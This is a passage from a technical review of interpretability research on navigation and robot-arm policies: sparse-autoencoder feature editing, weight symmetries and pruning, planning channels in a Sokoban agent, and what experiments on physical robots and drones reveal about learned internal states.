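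They then edited the hidden state. A normal agent most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but an agent given the hidden state from the best route through the same maze needed about 50. This still worked when they kept only the ten combinations of units that correlated best with the shape of the agent's path and randomised everything else. When they randomised those ten combinations and kept the rest, the agent needed about 250 steps again.

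This is good evidence that the selected combinations carry route information the agent can use. It is weaker evidence that the agent depends on them, because without them the agent lost only the benefit of the transplant. The paper's introduction reports longer paths and a lower success rate, which would be stronger evidence, but the detailed results do not show the agent doing worse than normal.

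### Sparse autoencoders and a navigation policy for drones

The maze researchers found their channels by eye, which works only if single channels have clear meanings. A sparse autoencoder searches for meaningful combinations automatically. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations h from a list of features z, most of which must be zero at any moment. In its basic form,

z = max(0, Wh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c,

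and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature has its own direction in the layer (a column of D) and can involve many units. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the features mean, if anything.

In 2026 several groups used this method on robot policies. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly eight small drones around obstacles to their goals. Each drone receives its own state, the relative states of its two nearest neighbours, and the distances to obstacles around it, but has no camera.

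Das and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a layer of 30 activations and selected the features that correlated best with a behaviour they wanted to change. They kept the original policy's weights fixed and used PPO to train a second policy that edits these features. At every step, it replaces each feature value zᵢ with mᵢzᵢ + cᵢ. In one task, the drones had to fly in groups of four, each forming a square. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated environments. Formation error is the average relative error in the distances between drones.

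| Edit | Formation error | Drones that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 99.7% |
| Replace activations with the autoencoder's copy | 0.284 | 99.0% |
| Fixed shift along one feature | 0.466 | 0% |
| Learned shifts of selected features | 0.096 | 81.4% |
| Learned scaling and shifts of selected features | 0.086 | 99.4% |
| Learned scaling and shifts of all 30 activations | 0.797 | 12.7% |

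The autoencoder clearly helped, since editing the activations directly worked badly. Edits also had to vary with the situation, because a fixed shift ruined the policy. The researchers also flew the formation with real drones, but they report only example flights.

In another task, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras. The method reduced camera detections from about 3,600 to 1,150 per episode. The original policy had never encountered such cameras, so none of its features could represent them. The second policy received the camera information and learned to avoid detection by adjusting features related to motion. This shows that the features are useful for controlling the drones, but not what they normally do in the original policy.

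The instruction-following policies that Makowski and colleagues steered navigate with cameras, but those experiments did not use autoencoders.

### Features in policies for robot arms

Most of the other work concerns policies that only manipulate objects. OpenVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. They learned mainly from demonstrations, so results from them may not carry over to navigation policies trained with reward.

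Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, first checked whether the robot could still work when an autoencoder's copy replaced a layer's activations. It could with π0.5, but with OpenVLA the success rate fell from 68% to zero at one layer, even though the copy captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations. Small errors changed the chosen movements and then accumulated, and the arm often stopped moving.

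They therefore added only the change caused by an edit, h′ = h + Dz′ − Dz, which keeps everything the autoencoder misses. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how often the robot completed its task. The activity of some of these features changed at key moments, such as when the gripper closed.

| Edited layer | No edit | Features linked to key moments | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
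| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The OpenVLA features clearly mattered more than random ones. In the action part of π0.5, however, features chosen only for being highly active did just as much damage as those chosen for a task. In both models, features chosen for one task did nearly as much damage on other tasks, so they probably contribute to arm movements in general rather than to one particular event.

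Amplifying a feature can have a gentler effect. Multiplying one feature in π0.5 by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm, and every attempt succeeded. But the first feature came from the random sample, so the ranking had missed it.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested whether features' names predict their effects. They gave a feature a name such as "arm moves down next" only if it was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and checked the name on new episodes. They then held features at a high value while OpenVLA ran in simulation. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features and random directions in the activations had little effect.

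In π0.5, the same edit moved the arm the wrong way. A feature named for movement along +x was active during that movement, as its name suggested, but keeping its activation high reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%.

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch without using autoencoders. They trained linear classifiers to tell activations that led to failure from those that led to success, and used the classifiers' weights to steer π0.5. Average success on 15 altered tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. For each task, the researchers chose by trial whether to steer towards or away from what the classifier labelled failure. They steered towards it in six tasks, and success rose in five of them. So even when a direction predicts failure and steering along it changes behaviour, the prediction may not explain the change.

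Researchers also disagree about whether autoencoder features are general. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and others classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest responded only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low proportions to the earlier method, which averaged activations over a whole camera frame before training the autoencoder. Their own method treats each part of the input separately, and two autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared more than 80% of their named features.

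Standard quality scores cannot settle this question. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six scores used for autoencoders on language models. Two were unreliable at their usual settings, and with some settings they got worse as the autoencoder trained longer. Most of the others were poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. Running the robot with an edited feature is a more direct test, but each trial takes many steps, which Jin and colleagues say limits how many features and scenes they can cover.

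## Reading the learned procedure from the weights

Experiments on activations cover only the scenes and edits that researchers try. A network's weights are the same in every scene, so a procedure read from them would also hold for untested inputs, as the rule for the nine-weight policy does. Such a rule is much harder to find in a deep network, partly because very different sets of weights can produce exactly the same policy.

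### Different weights, same policy

One version of the toy policy included min(r, 2) in its score for turning right, where r is the free space on the right in metres. A network can compute this with two hidden ReLU units, which output zero when their input sum is negative.

| Version | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Output at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, r) | max(0, r − 2) | A − B | 3 − 1 = 2 |
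| Units swapped | max(0, r − 2) | max(0, r) | B − A | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Unit B rescaled | max(0, r) | max(0, 2r − 4) | A − B/2 | 3 − 2/2 = 2 |

All three versions give the same output for every r. In the last row, unit B has twice its original incoming weight and bias (the constant term) and half its outgoing weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule: multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the function unchanged. Reordering the hidden units also leaves it unchanged, and the number of ways to order 512 units has more than 1,100 digits.

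*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists other changes of this kind. A network computes the same function if all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit change sign. One can also insert any invertible matrix g and its inverse between two layers that have no nonlinearity between them, since W₂g⁻¹gW₁ = W₂W₁. Reordering works with every type of unit, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that continuous rescaling fails for tanh and sigmoid units.

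A single weight therefore has no fixed meaning, but some combinations of weights do. In every row of the table, the unit that caps the score switches on at r = 2, and the product of its incoming and outgoing weights is −1.

### What pruning reveals about the inputs

Rescaling also makes a weight's size an unreliable guide to its importance. The rescaled unit B has a smaller outgoing weight than the original but the same effect. Even so, deleting the smallest weights is a common way to shrink a network, and the remaining weights can be informative.

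Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained again. Ten such rounds leave about 11% of the weights. In one task, a top-down navigation game, the agent collects coins on a 10 × 20 grid while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The layout never changes. The network receives six maps of the grid, a total of 1,200 yes-or-no inputs.

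Pruning removed the largest share of weights from the input layer and disconnected some inputs completely. On the enemy map, the patrols cannot reach any of the disconnected squares. A fully connected network trained on only the remaining inputs learned as quickly as one that received all the inputs. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the pruned network kept information about enemy bullets only where they could hit the agent at the next step.

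These results show which inputs are enough to learn the task, but not which inputs the original network used, because the network trains again after every round of pruning and may arrive at a different policy. The outcome also depends on the starting weights. A common initialisation method gives smaller weights to layers with many inputs, so pruning removes more weights from those layers for that reason alone.

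In several simulated robot-control tasks, agents with about 10% of the full network's weights learned to perform as well as agents with all of them. Agents trained by reward tolerated less pruning than agents trained to imitate an expert, perhaps because exploration requires more parameters. In *RLx2* (2022), networks that could change their connections during reward training outperformed networks restricted to connections chosen by earlier pruning, whereas both did well at imitation.

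A pruned input layer can show that a policy depends on an enemy's position, but not how later layers turn that information into a route.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

The most detailed account of how weights produce a route concerns an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around a small warehouse, seen from above, and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

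*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network used in this work. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of grids, updated by convolution, so each number in memory belongs to a place on the board. The standard DRC has three ConvLSTM layers and runs all three layers three times before each move. Each repetition is called a tick.

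After a billion steps of model-free training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent with an explicit model of the game solved 84%, and a network with an ordinary LSTM, which has no spatial layout, solved 74%. When Guez and colleagues made the DRC wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels, while the LSTM network did not improve. They took the DRC's improvement as a sign of planning, since a planner should benefit from extra computation.

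Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC they had trained themselves. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next be pushed off it, if any, and which direction the agent would next enter it from. Probes that used only the square's 32 activations in one layer did far better than probes that used the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait.

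They then added the probes' weights to the agent's memory to make it take a longer route than usual. Editing one layer made the agent walk the long way round in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Making it push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. The plan therefore influenced behaviour. In examples, its routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search. These observations do not show which weights extend the plan.

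### A plan written in channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this process to the weights of another DRC, trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. The network's input is a colour image of 10 × 10 pixels, one per square, in which the agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red. The outer squares are always walls.

An encoder of two convolutional layers passes the image to three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. The hidden state therefore has 96 channels, or 9,600 numbers. Each layer updates its hidden state h and a second memory c, called the cell state, by

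c = f ⊙ c_previous + i ⊙ j,  h = o ⊙ tanh(c),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gates i, j, f and o are grids of numbers that the layer computes from the encoded image, the layer below (or, for the first layer, the last one) and its own previous hidden state. It does this with kernels, the small grids of weights used in convolution.

The researchers simplified these equations by replacing parts with their average values. Doing this to the f gate reduced the solve rate by only 2.7%, while doing it to any of the other three gates left the network unable to solve any level. Replacing the old cell state at the start of each move reduced the solve rate by 21%, so an account that leaves it out covers most, but not all, of the network's ability.

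They inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will be pushed in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned movements in two or more directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at its own square |
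| Next move, global | 4 | The same move, repeated across the whole board |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern the researchers could identify |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are called path channels. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel at the next two. This is simpler than using a probe, because a person can read the plan directly from single channels. The encoding still has arbitrary features: some channels mark a planned move with negative numbers, and most are shifted by about one square relative to the board.

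Short-term path channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term path channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

### How the kernels build a route

In a level with open floor between a box near the top left and a target further down and to the right, the box can go down then right, or right then down. Both routes are equally short.

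The encoder starts the plan. Its two layers have no nonlinearity, so the inserted-matrix problem affects their separate weights but not their product. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied both layers' weights together with the next layer's input weights, which gave kernels of 9 × 9 squares that act directly on the image. These kernels activate the "down" and "right" channels around the box. They also activate the "right" channel to the left of the target and the "down" channel above it, since pushes from those squares would move a box onto the target.

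Other kernels extend these fragments. Along one row, a much simplified update for the "right" channel would be

R_new(x) = tanh( a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) + s(x) ),

where R(x) is the channel's value at square x. The weight a extends a path forward from the box, b extends it backward from the target, and s(x) contains signals about objects and walls. Because a push to the right always moves a box one square to the right, the same weights work everywhere on the board. The kernels thus contain part of a model of how the game works, although training never asked for one.

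Turns require kernels that connect different channels, such as "down" at one square to "right" at the next. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones for straight paths, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. In the example, both routes soon connect the box to the target.

The network then selects one of the two routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains. Here "down" remains because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel does. The network completes this selection by the sixth tick, before the agent's second move. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

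Because the agent must push a box from above to move it down, another set of kernels copies the "down" path into an agent-movement channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also plan the agent's walk to the box. Next-move channels then pick out the part of this plan at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the output layers read it.

The path channels have negative values at walls, and these values stop a path from extending through them. The extension kernels also carry the negative values back along a path that has hit a wall, erasing its last few steps. In one larger level, the path from the target went straight past a junction and ended at a wall. The negative values spread back and weakened the path at the junction, a different branch took over, and the network found the solution. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive,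 the network planned a route through it.

They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive in long-term channels prevented the collapse in 85% of cases, compared with 49% in short-term channels. The lower figure is expected, because negative values in short-term channels also help to choose between routes.

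### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing that of other channels. At each step, the researchers set the previous values of a group of channels to zero but let the network compute new ones from the current image. On the harder levels, this reduced the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing more channels would do more damage in any case, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels clearly matter more, though the others also contribute.

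The researchers also tested whether they could change the agent's next move by editing activations. The table shows how often this worked in 10,000 situations when they edited the labelled channels and when they used directions found by probes.

| Plan edited | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The advantage is large for agent movement but only 3.8 percentage points for box movement, where each of the two figures has a margin of error above two points. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the next-move channels worked about 99% of the time, but these channels are so close to the output that the result is weak evidence about planning.

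A stronger test of an explanation is whether it predicts something unexpected. In this account, the network usually picks the shortest route because it takes the fewest ticks to complete, not because the network measures length. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. Few behaviour tests would have uncovered this, because the network appears to favour short routes in normal play. Because the starting state was artificial, the experiment does not show that the network would make this mistake on its own.

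The account also suggested how to fix a failure on large boards. Activity along a path fades as the path gets longer. If each update passed on 90% of the previous square's value, a path would retain 35% of its strength after 10 squares and only 4% after 30. This would be enough for a 10 × 10 board but not for a 40 × 40 board. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the path would no longer fade, and tanh would keep its activity from growing without limit.

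Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, without retraining, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed results report success at 1.2 and show the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, unable to abandon a bad path. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that update the hidden state, so the repair was less precise than the explanation might suggest. The original output layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that predicts the next move.

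Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar structures. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, along with kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most also had clear suppression between rival directions. In the main network, this suppression appeared within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and then grew stronger. The channels' positions varied between networks, as expected if their order is arbitrary, so the researchers had to identify them by what they predicted.

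### What the Sokoban account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, they cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and start pushing another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The clear extension patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels, but most individual kernels deviate from them, often by a shift or an extra square or two.

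The paper also presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence for search is strong, since the researchers can identify the weights that extend, reject and select routes. Whether the network has its own goal depends more on the definition. Its search connects boxes to targets, but the activations that guide it do not include the penalty of 0.1 per move that was part of the training reward.

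### Why first-person agents are harder to read

This network is readable largely because of the game and the network's design. As in the maze network, each position in a channel corresponds to a fixed place on the board because the game is viewed from above. Here the memory has the same layout, so researchers can watch a plan form in it.

A first-person agent lacks this fixed layout, and its movements have less regular effects on what it sees. When it moves forward 0.25 metres, nearby objects shift a long way across the image and distant ones barely move, so no single small kernel can represent the effect of a step. A standard PointNav agent also has an LSTM memory, in which any value can influence any other and no value is tied to a particular place.

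No one appears to have published a comparable reading of the weights of a first-person camera agent. Even for recurrent agents that see only the cells around them, studies such as Simmons-Edler and colleagues' and *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* analysed behaviour and hidden states rather than weights.

The closest work concerns agents that have no camera. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used PPO to train recurrent agents to stop at a reward zone on a track. On half of the trials, nothing marked the zone, so an agent had to work out its location from its speed. They then split the matrix of recurrent weights into a sum of simple parts, called modes:

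W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each mode maps one pattern of activity (v) to another (u), with a strength σ. Unlike single weights, the strengths do not depend on the order of the units. The first two modes were much stronger than the rest, and activity in them closely followed the agent's location. These findings do not by themselves show that the two modes are the mechanism and the others are noise.

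Removing the weaker modes showed that they matter too. With only the five strongest modes, an agent still earned more than 75% of the rewards at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%. Accurate performance at unfamiliar speeds required more than 128. When the speed suddenly changed, the location estimate in the first two modes was wrong for one step, and the many weak modes together corrected it at the next step. A summary based on the strongest modes would therefore cover how the agent represents its location but not how it keeps that estimate accurate.

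Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) assigned each unit a position on a plane and penalised connections by size and length. During training, they let units swap places to shorten important connections. Their PPO agents moved through grids of 4 × 4 squares or 3 × 3 × 2 cells and received the coordinates of objects instead of images. The networks split into modules, one for each axis of movement, and the researchers edited the weights to confirm what each module did. With stronger penalties, the modules separated more clearly, but the success rate fell moderately and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles.

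## What experiments on physical robots add

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in simulators. A policy that works there can fail on a physical robot, even with the same weights, because real inputs produce different activations. A feature found in simulation may never become active on the robot, and a probe fitted to simulated activations may be inaccurate on real ones.

Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025, *SkyDreamer*) had to reproduce several of these differences in simulation before their policy could fly a real racing drone. The drone's camera records an image row by row, so the picture becomes skewed when the drone turns. The software that marks the racing gates in each picture sometimes marks machinery in the background instead. Images also reach the policy about 33 milliseconds late. At 13 metres per second, the drone travels 0.43 metres in that time, more than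 a quarter of the width of a 1.5-metre gate.

Ground robots have inertia too, so they take time to speed up and slow down, whereas a simulated agent in Habitat normally stops at once after each move. Buildings also change after someone has scanned them, as people move furniture or stand in doorways.

### Training with realistic motion

Janny and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe analysed 262 episodes of a physical robot navigating a real building, along with many more in simulation. Their PointNav agent receives a colour image and a scan of obstacle distances from four depth cameras. It also receives odometry (position and speed estimated from wheel rotation), a second position estimate from a laser scanner, the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point, and its previous action. A two-layer GRU combines these inputs. About three times a second, the agent chooses one of 28 combinations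 of forward and turning speed.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 500 million steps in Habitat. They added a model of the robot's motion to the simulator and fitted it to recordings of the real robot. In this model, the speed approaches the commanded value gradually and can overshoot it. The table compares the agent's success rates with those of two agents trained without the motion model.

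| Agent | In its own training simulator | In a simulator with realistic motion | In the real building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed movements, no motion model | 91.6% | 29.1% | 0% |
| 28 speed commands, no motion model | 98.3% | 27.6% | 10% |
| 28 speed commands, with motion model | 97.6% | 97.6% | 92.5% |

The last two agents have the same design, so the motion model accounts for the difference between 10% and 92.5%. High scores in the training simulator did not predict this difference. The 92.5% figure comes from 80 real-world episodes, and the other two real-world figures come from 20 each.

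The real test was also easier in one respect, since the robot only had to stop within 1 metre of the goal, instead of the 0.2 metres required in simulation. Its routes were less direct as well, with an SPL of 0.61 in the real building compared with 0.82 in a simulated copy.

Delay caused less trouble than inertia. When the researchers varied the time between observation and decision from 130 to 325 milliseconds, the real robot never failed more than one of 14 episodes.

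### Prediction and correction

A robot can estimate its position from its sensors, or it can calculate how far its last commands should have moved it. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics, combines the two in a repeating cycle. It predicts the new position x⁻ from a model of the robot's motion, then corrects the prediction with a measurement z:

x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻),  K = P / (P + R).

Here P is the variance (expected squared error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the model predicts that the robot is 2.30 metres along a corridor, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, while odometry gives 2.40 metres, with a typical error of 0.05 metres. Then K is 0.01/0.0125, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 2.38 metres. If the wheels slip and the typical odometry error rises to 0.2 metres, K falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 2.32 metres.

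To test whether training had produced a similar cycle in their agent, Janny and colleagues disturbed each half of that cycle in simulation. They either added noise to the odometry or changed the robot's damping, response time or top speed, so that commands no longer had their usual effect. To compare these changes, they replayed 1,000 five-second sequences of commands with and without each change and measured the average distance between the two paths. They then plotted the agent's success rate against this distance.

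At the same distance, odometry noise did the most harm. Changes to response time and damping harmed the agent trained with realistic motion almost as much. The agent therefore relies both on its measurements and on its commands having their usual effect, as it would if it predicted its position and then corrected the prediction.

But a policy can depend on its robot's dynamics without predicting anything. If the policy has learned to brake half a metre before the goal because that distance suits its robot, it will overshoot when the robot responds more slowly. A Kalman filter also adjusts K to the reliability of each source, and the tests do not show whether the agent does this too. A more direct test would be to falsify a single odometry reading and measure how far the position decoded from the agent's memory moves towards the false value.

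The researchers also trained an agent under randomly varied dynamics and gave it the true values of those dynamics as an extra input. This raised success under changed dynamics by up to 31 percentage points. The gain shows that information about dynamics is useful to such a policy, but not that the original agent infers this information on its own.

*Mapless Humanoid Navigation Using Learned Latent Dynamics* (Brandenburger, Rodriguez and Behnke, 2021) describes a walking robot with one network that predicts its next internal state and another that corrects the prediction with new sensor data. An engineer can examine each network separately, whereas in the Naver Labs agent any prediction and correction take place within the same GRU.

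### Positions six seconds ahead

If the agent forecasts its own motion, a probe might decode the forecast from its memory. Janny and colleagues saved hidden states from 500,000 simulated episodes and trained probes to predict the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps, which span a little over six seconds. The table gives average errors for 39,000 paths in unfamiliar buildings.

| Probe | Position error |
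|---|---|
| Linear, from the hidden state alone | 0.77 m |
| The agent's own GRU, run forward without new observations | 0.56 m |
| Linear, with the goal and the action just before the predicted position | 0.44 m |

The robot can travel more than 6 metres in this time, so even the largest error is fairly small. The third probe has an unfair advantage because it receives an action that the agent chose later, in response to observations the agent had not yet made when the researchers saved the hidden state. In the second probe, an extra trained network replaces the missing observations, and this network may do part of the forecasting.

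The first probe gives the clearest evidence, but it needs to be compared with a guess based on the robot's current speed and turning rate. That guess might do nearly as well, because a robot rolling down a corridor usually keeps going. The position information in this memory could also come from an auxiliary loss as well as from reward, since that loss trained the network to predict where the goal was relative to the robot.

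### Local maps and older observations

Janny and colleagues trained another probe in simulated buildings to predict an occupancy map of the 3 × 3 metres around the robot from the agent's hidden state. They then applied it to hidden states from 14 real episodes. The maps matched the real building well, even near doors and glass walls, but had large errors in the depth cameras' blind area. This suggests that the network encodes nearby obstacles in much the same way in simulation and in the real building.

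Finding a local map is compatible with the inconclusive result of the earlier search for maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras. The aim of that search was to recover the surroundings of the agent's whole path at the end of an episode, including rooms long out of view. The local map extends only 1.5 metres to each side of the robot, and the network has just received a scan of most of that area. An agent could hold a good local map at every step and still forget each room as it leaves.

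*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised test that helps explain why older observations are harder to keep. A network receives the coordinates of landmarks relative to a moving robot, a yes-or-no label for each landmark, and the robot's exact movements. At the end, it must recall every label and give every landmark's position relative to where the robot is now. An LSTM recalled all the labels but misplaced the landmarks, with larger errors for landmarks it had been given earlier.

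The difficulty is that remembered positions go out of date whenever the robot moves. If the robot turns left by an angle θ, a landmark at (x, y) moves to

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

from the robot's point of view. The network has to multiply what it remembers by numbers that depend on the latest movement. The researchers added a multiplication of this kind to the LSTM's update, and the errors became much smaller. In simulated mazes, stairs and fields of pillars or pits, the change raised the success rate of navigation agents from 63.5% to 76.5%. The agent with the standard LSTM sometimes failed to avoid a pit that it had seen earlier but that was no longer in view.

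A policy with this kind of memory also drives a real robot with legs and wheels, using one forward-facing depth camera. An attention layer sets how much each part of the depth image contributes to the memory. In one real scene with two pillars, the layer weighted the left pillar most when the robot turned left and the right pillar most when it turned right. The weights depend on the robot's motion. Editing a pillar out of the depth image would show whether the pillar also affects the steering.

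### Erasing the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues tested how much the real robot depends on older memories by setting its hidden state to zero at regular intervals. At each reset, they re-expressed the goal's coordinates relative to the robot's current position, so the agent lost its record of the episode but still had the goal's location. Success fell from 100% without resets to 85% with resets every 30 seconds, 80% with resets every 10 seconds and 75% with resets every 3 seconds. The robot got stuck more often because it had lost its record of which areas it had already explored.

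The true fall may be smaller. The paper reports 14 episodes, but rates of 85%, 80% and 75% are impossible with 14 and would fit 20. On the paper's set of 20 routes, the agent with its normal memory succeeded 92.5% of the time, so the fairer comparison may be between 92.5% and 75%. In either case, three seconds of memory was enough for most routes in this building, whereas blind agents almost always failed when they had only the latest observation.

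The researchers normally erase the robot's memory (its hidden state) when it comes within 2 metres of the goal, and the 100% figure depends on this step. Without it, success was only 40%, partly because the robot stopped too early. They suspect the problem comes from giving the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point. The memory that helps the robot explore therefore seems to interfere with the last part of its route.

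### Odometry, scans and colour images

Shapley values, which underlie the SHAP method described earlier, can also measure how much each input contributes to an agent's success. Janny and colleagues calculated them for the success rate and SPL by replacing inputs with readings from other scenes. Odometry and the obstacle scan contributed far more than the colour image, the laser-based position and the previous action.

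Two results from the real robot complicate this ranking. When the researchers replaced the laser-based position with one computed from camera images, success fell from 100% to 42.9%, mainly because the robot did not stop in the right place. Errors in an input with a low Shapley value therefore made most episodes fail. One untested explanation is that a plausible but slightly wrong position may do more harm than one from an unrelated scene, which the network might learn to disregard.

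The second result is that randomly altering the colour camera's images while the real robot was driving, as the researchers had done during training, improved success by about 15%. A network that ignored these images would not have benefited. Perhaps colour adds little useful information, but unfamiliar real images still disturb the network's calculations.

### Blocked routes and long-term plans

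Janny and colleagues did not find evidence that the agent makes correct long-term plans. They compared its actions in 60 real episodes with those of a planning program that had a floor plan. The two agreed near doors and other bottlenecks, but the robot always failed on one route where the walking distance was much longer than the straight-line distance. In another episode, it showed what the researchers call "tunnel vision" when it tried to take a path that a person at the starting point could have seen was blocked.

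The researchers did find signs of longer-term evaluation in the value head. During a demonstration, people blocked the doorway that the robot was heading for. The value estimate fell as the robot tried another way round, and became negative when the robot met glass panels. It rose sharply once the robot turned back, and ended at 2.5, the reward for success. This evidence comes from one episode that the researchers analysed afterwards, and the policy does not use the value estimate to choose actions. Estimating how promising a situation is also does not require a planned route.

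### A racing drone with a readable state

Verraest and colleagues designed their drone policy so that people could read its internal state. The policy receives black-and-white images of the gates, readings of the drone's rotation and motor speeds, and the layout of the next few gates, and it controls the four motors directly. They used model-based reinforcement learning, in which one network learns to predict how its internal state will change and the policy is trained on these predictions. They also trained an extra output layer to estimate the drone's position, speed, camera angle and physical properties from this internal state, using the true values from the simulator.

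Training required the network to make these facts decodable, so successful readouts are expected and failures are more informative. In tests on 20 simulated drones with different properties, the typical error was 10 to 15 centimetres for position and about 1 degree for camera angle. The network also identified thrust and maximum motor speed well, usually within about a second. It could not identify air resistance or how strongly the motors turned the drone left and right. In general, it was best at estimating properties that strongly and directly affected its inputs.

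The real drone completed all 75 counted laps on three small tracks. In one flight, a failing battery reduced the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below any value used in training. The estimate decoded from the network dropped too, and the drone changed its path and finished. Verraest and colleagues conclude that the estimate lets the policy adapt. But weaker motors would have changed the path anyway, and some training runs produced poor estimates of physical properties without making the drone fly much worse. Changing only the estimate inside the network, much as other researchers edited AwareVLN's activations on a real robot, could show whether the policy uses it.

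The decoded position affects the flight because the designers made the control software use it to detect when the drone has passed a gate. The software then gives the network the layout of the next gates. In one flight, the decoded position never crossed the threshold for detecting a passed gate, so the flight plan did not advance and the team aborted the flight. They then moved the threshold by 15 centimetres.

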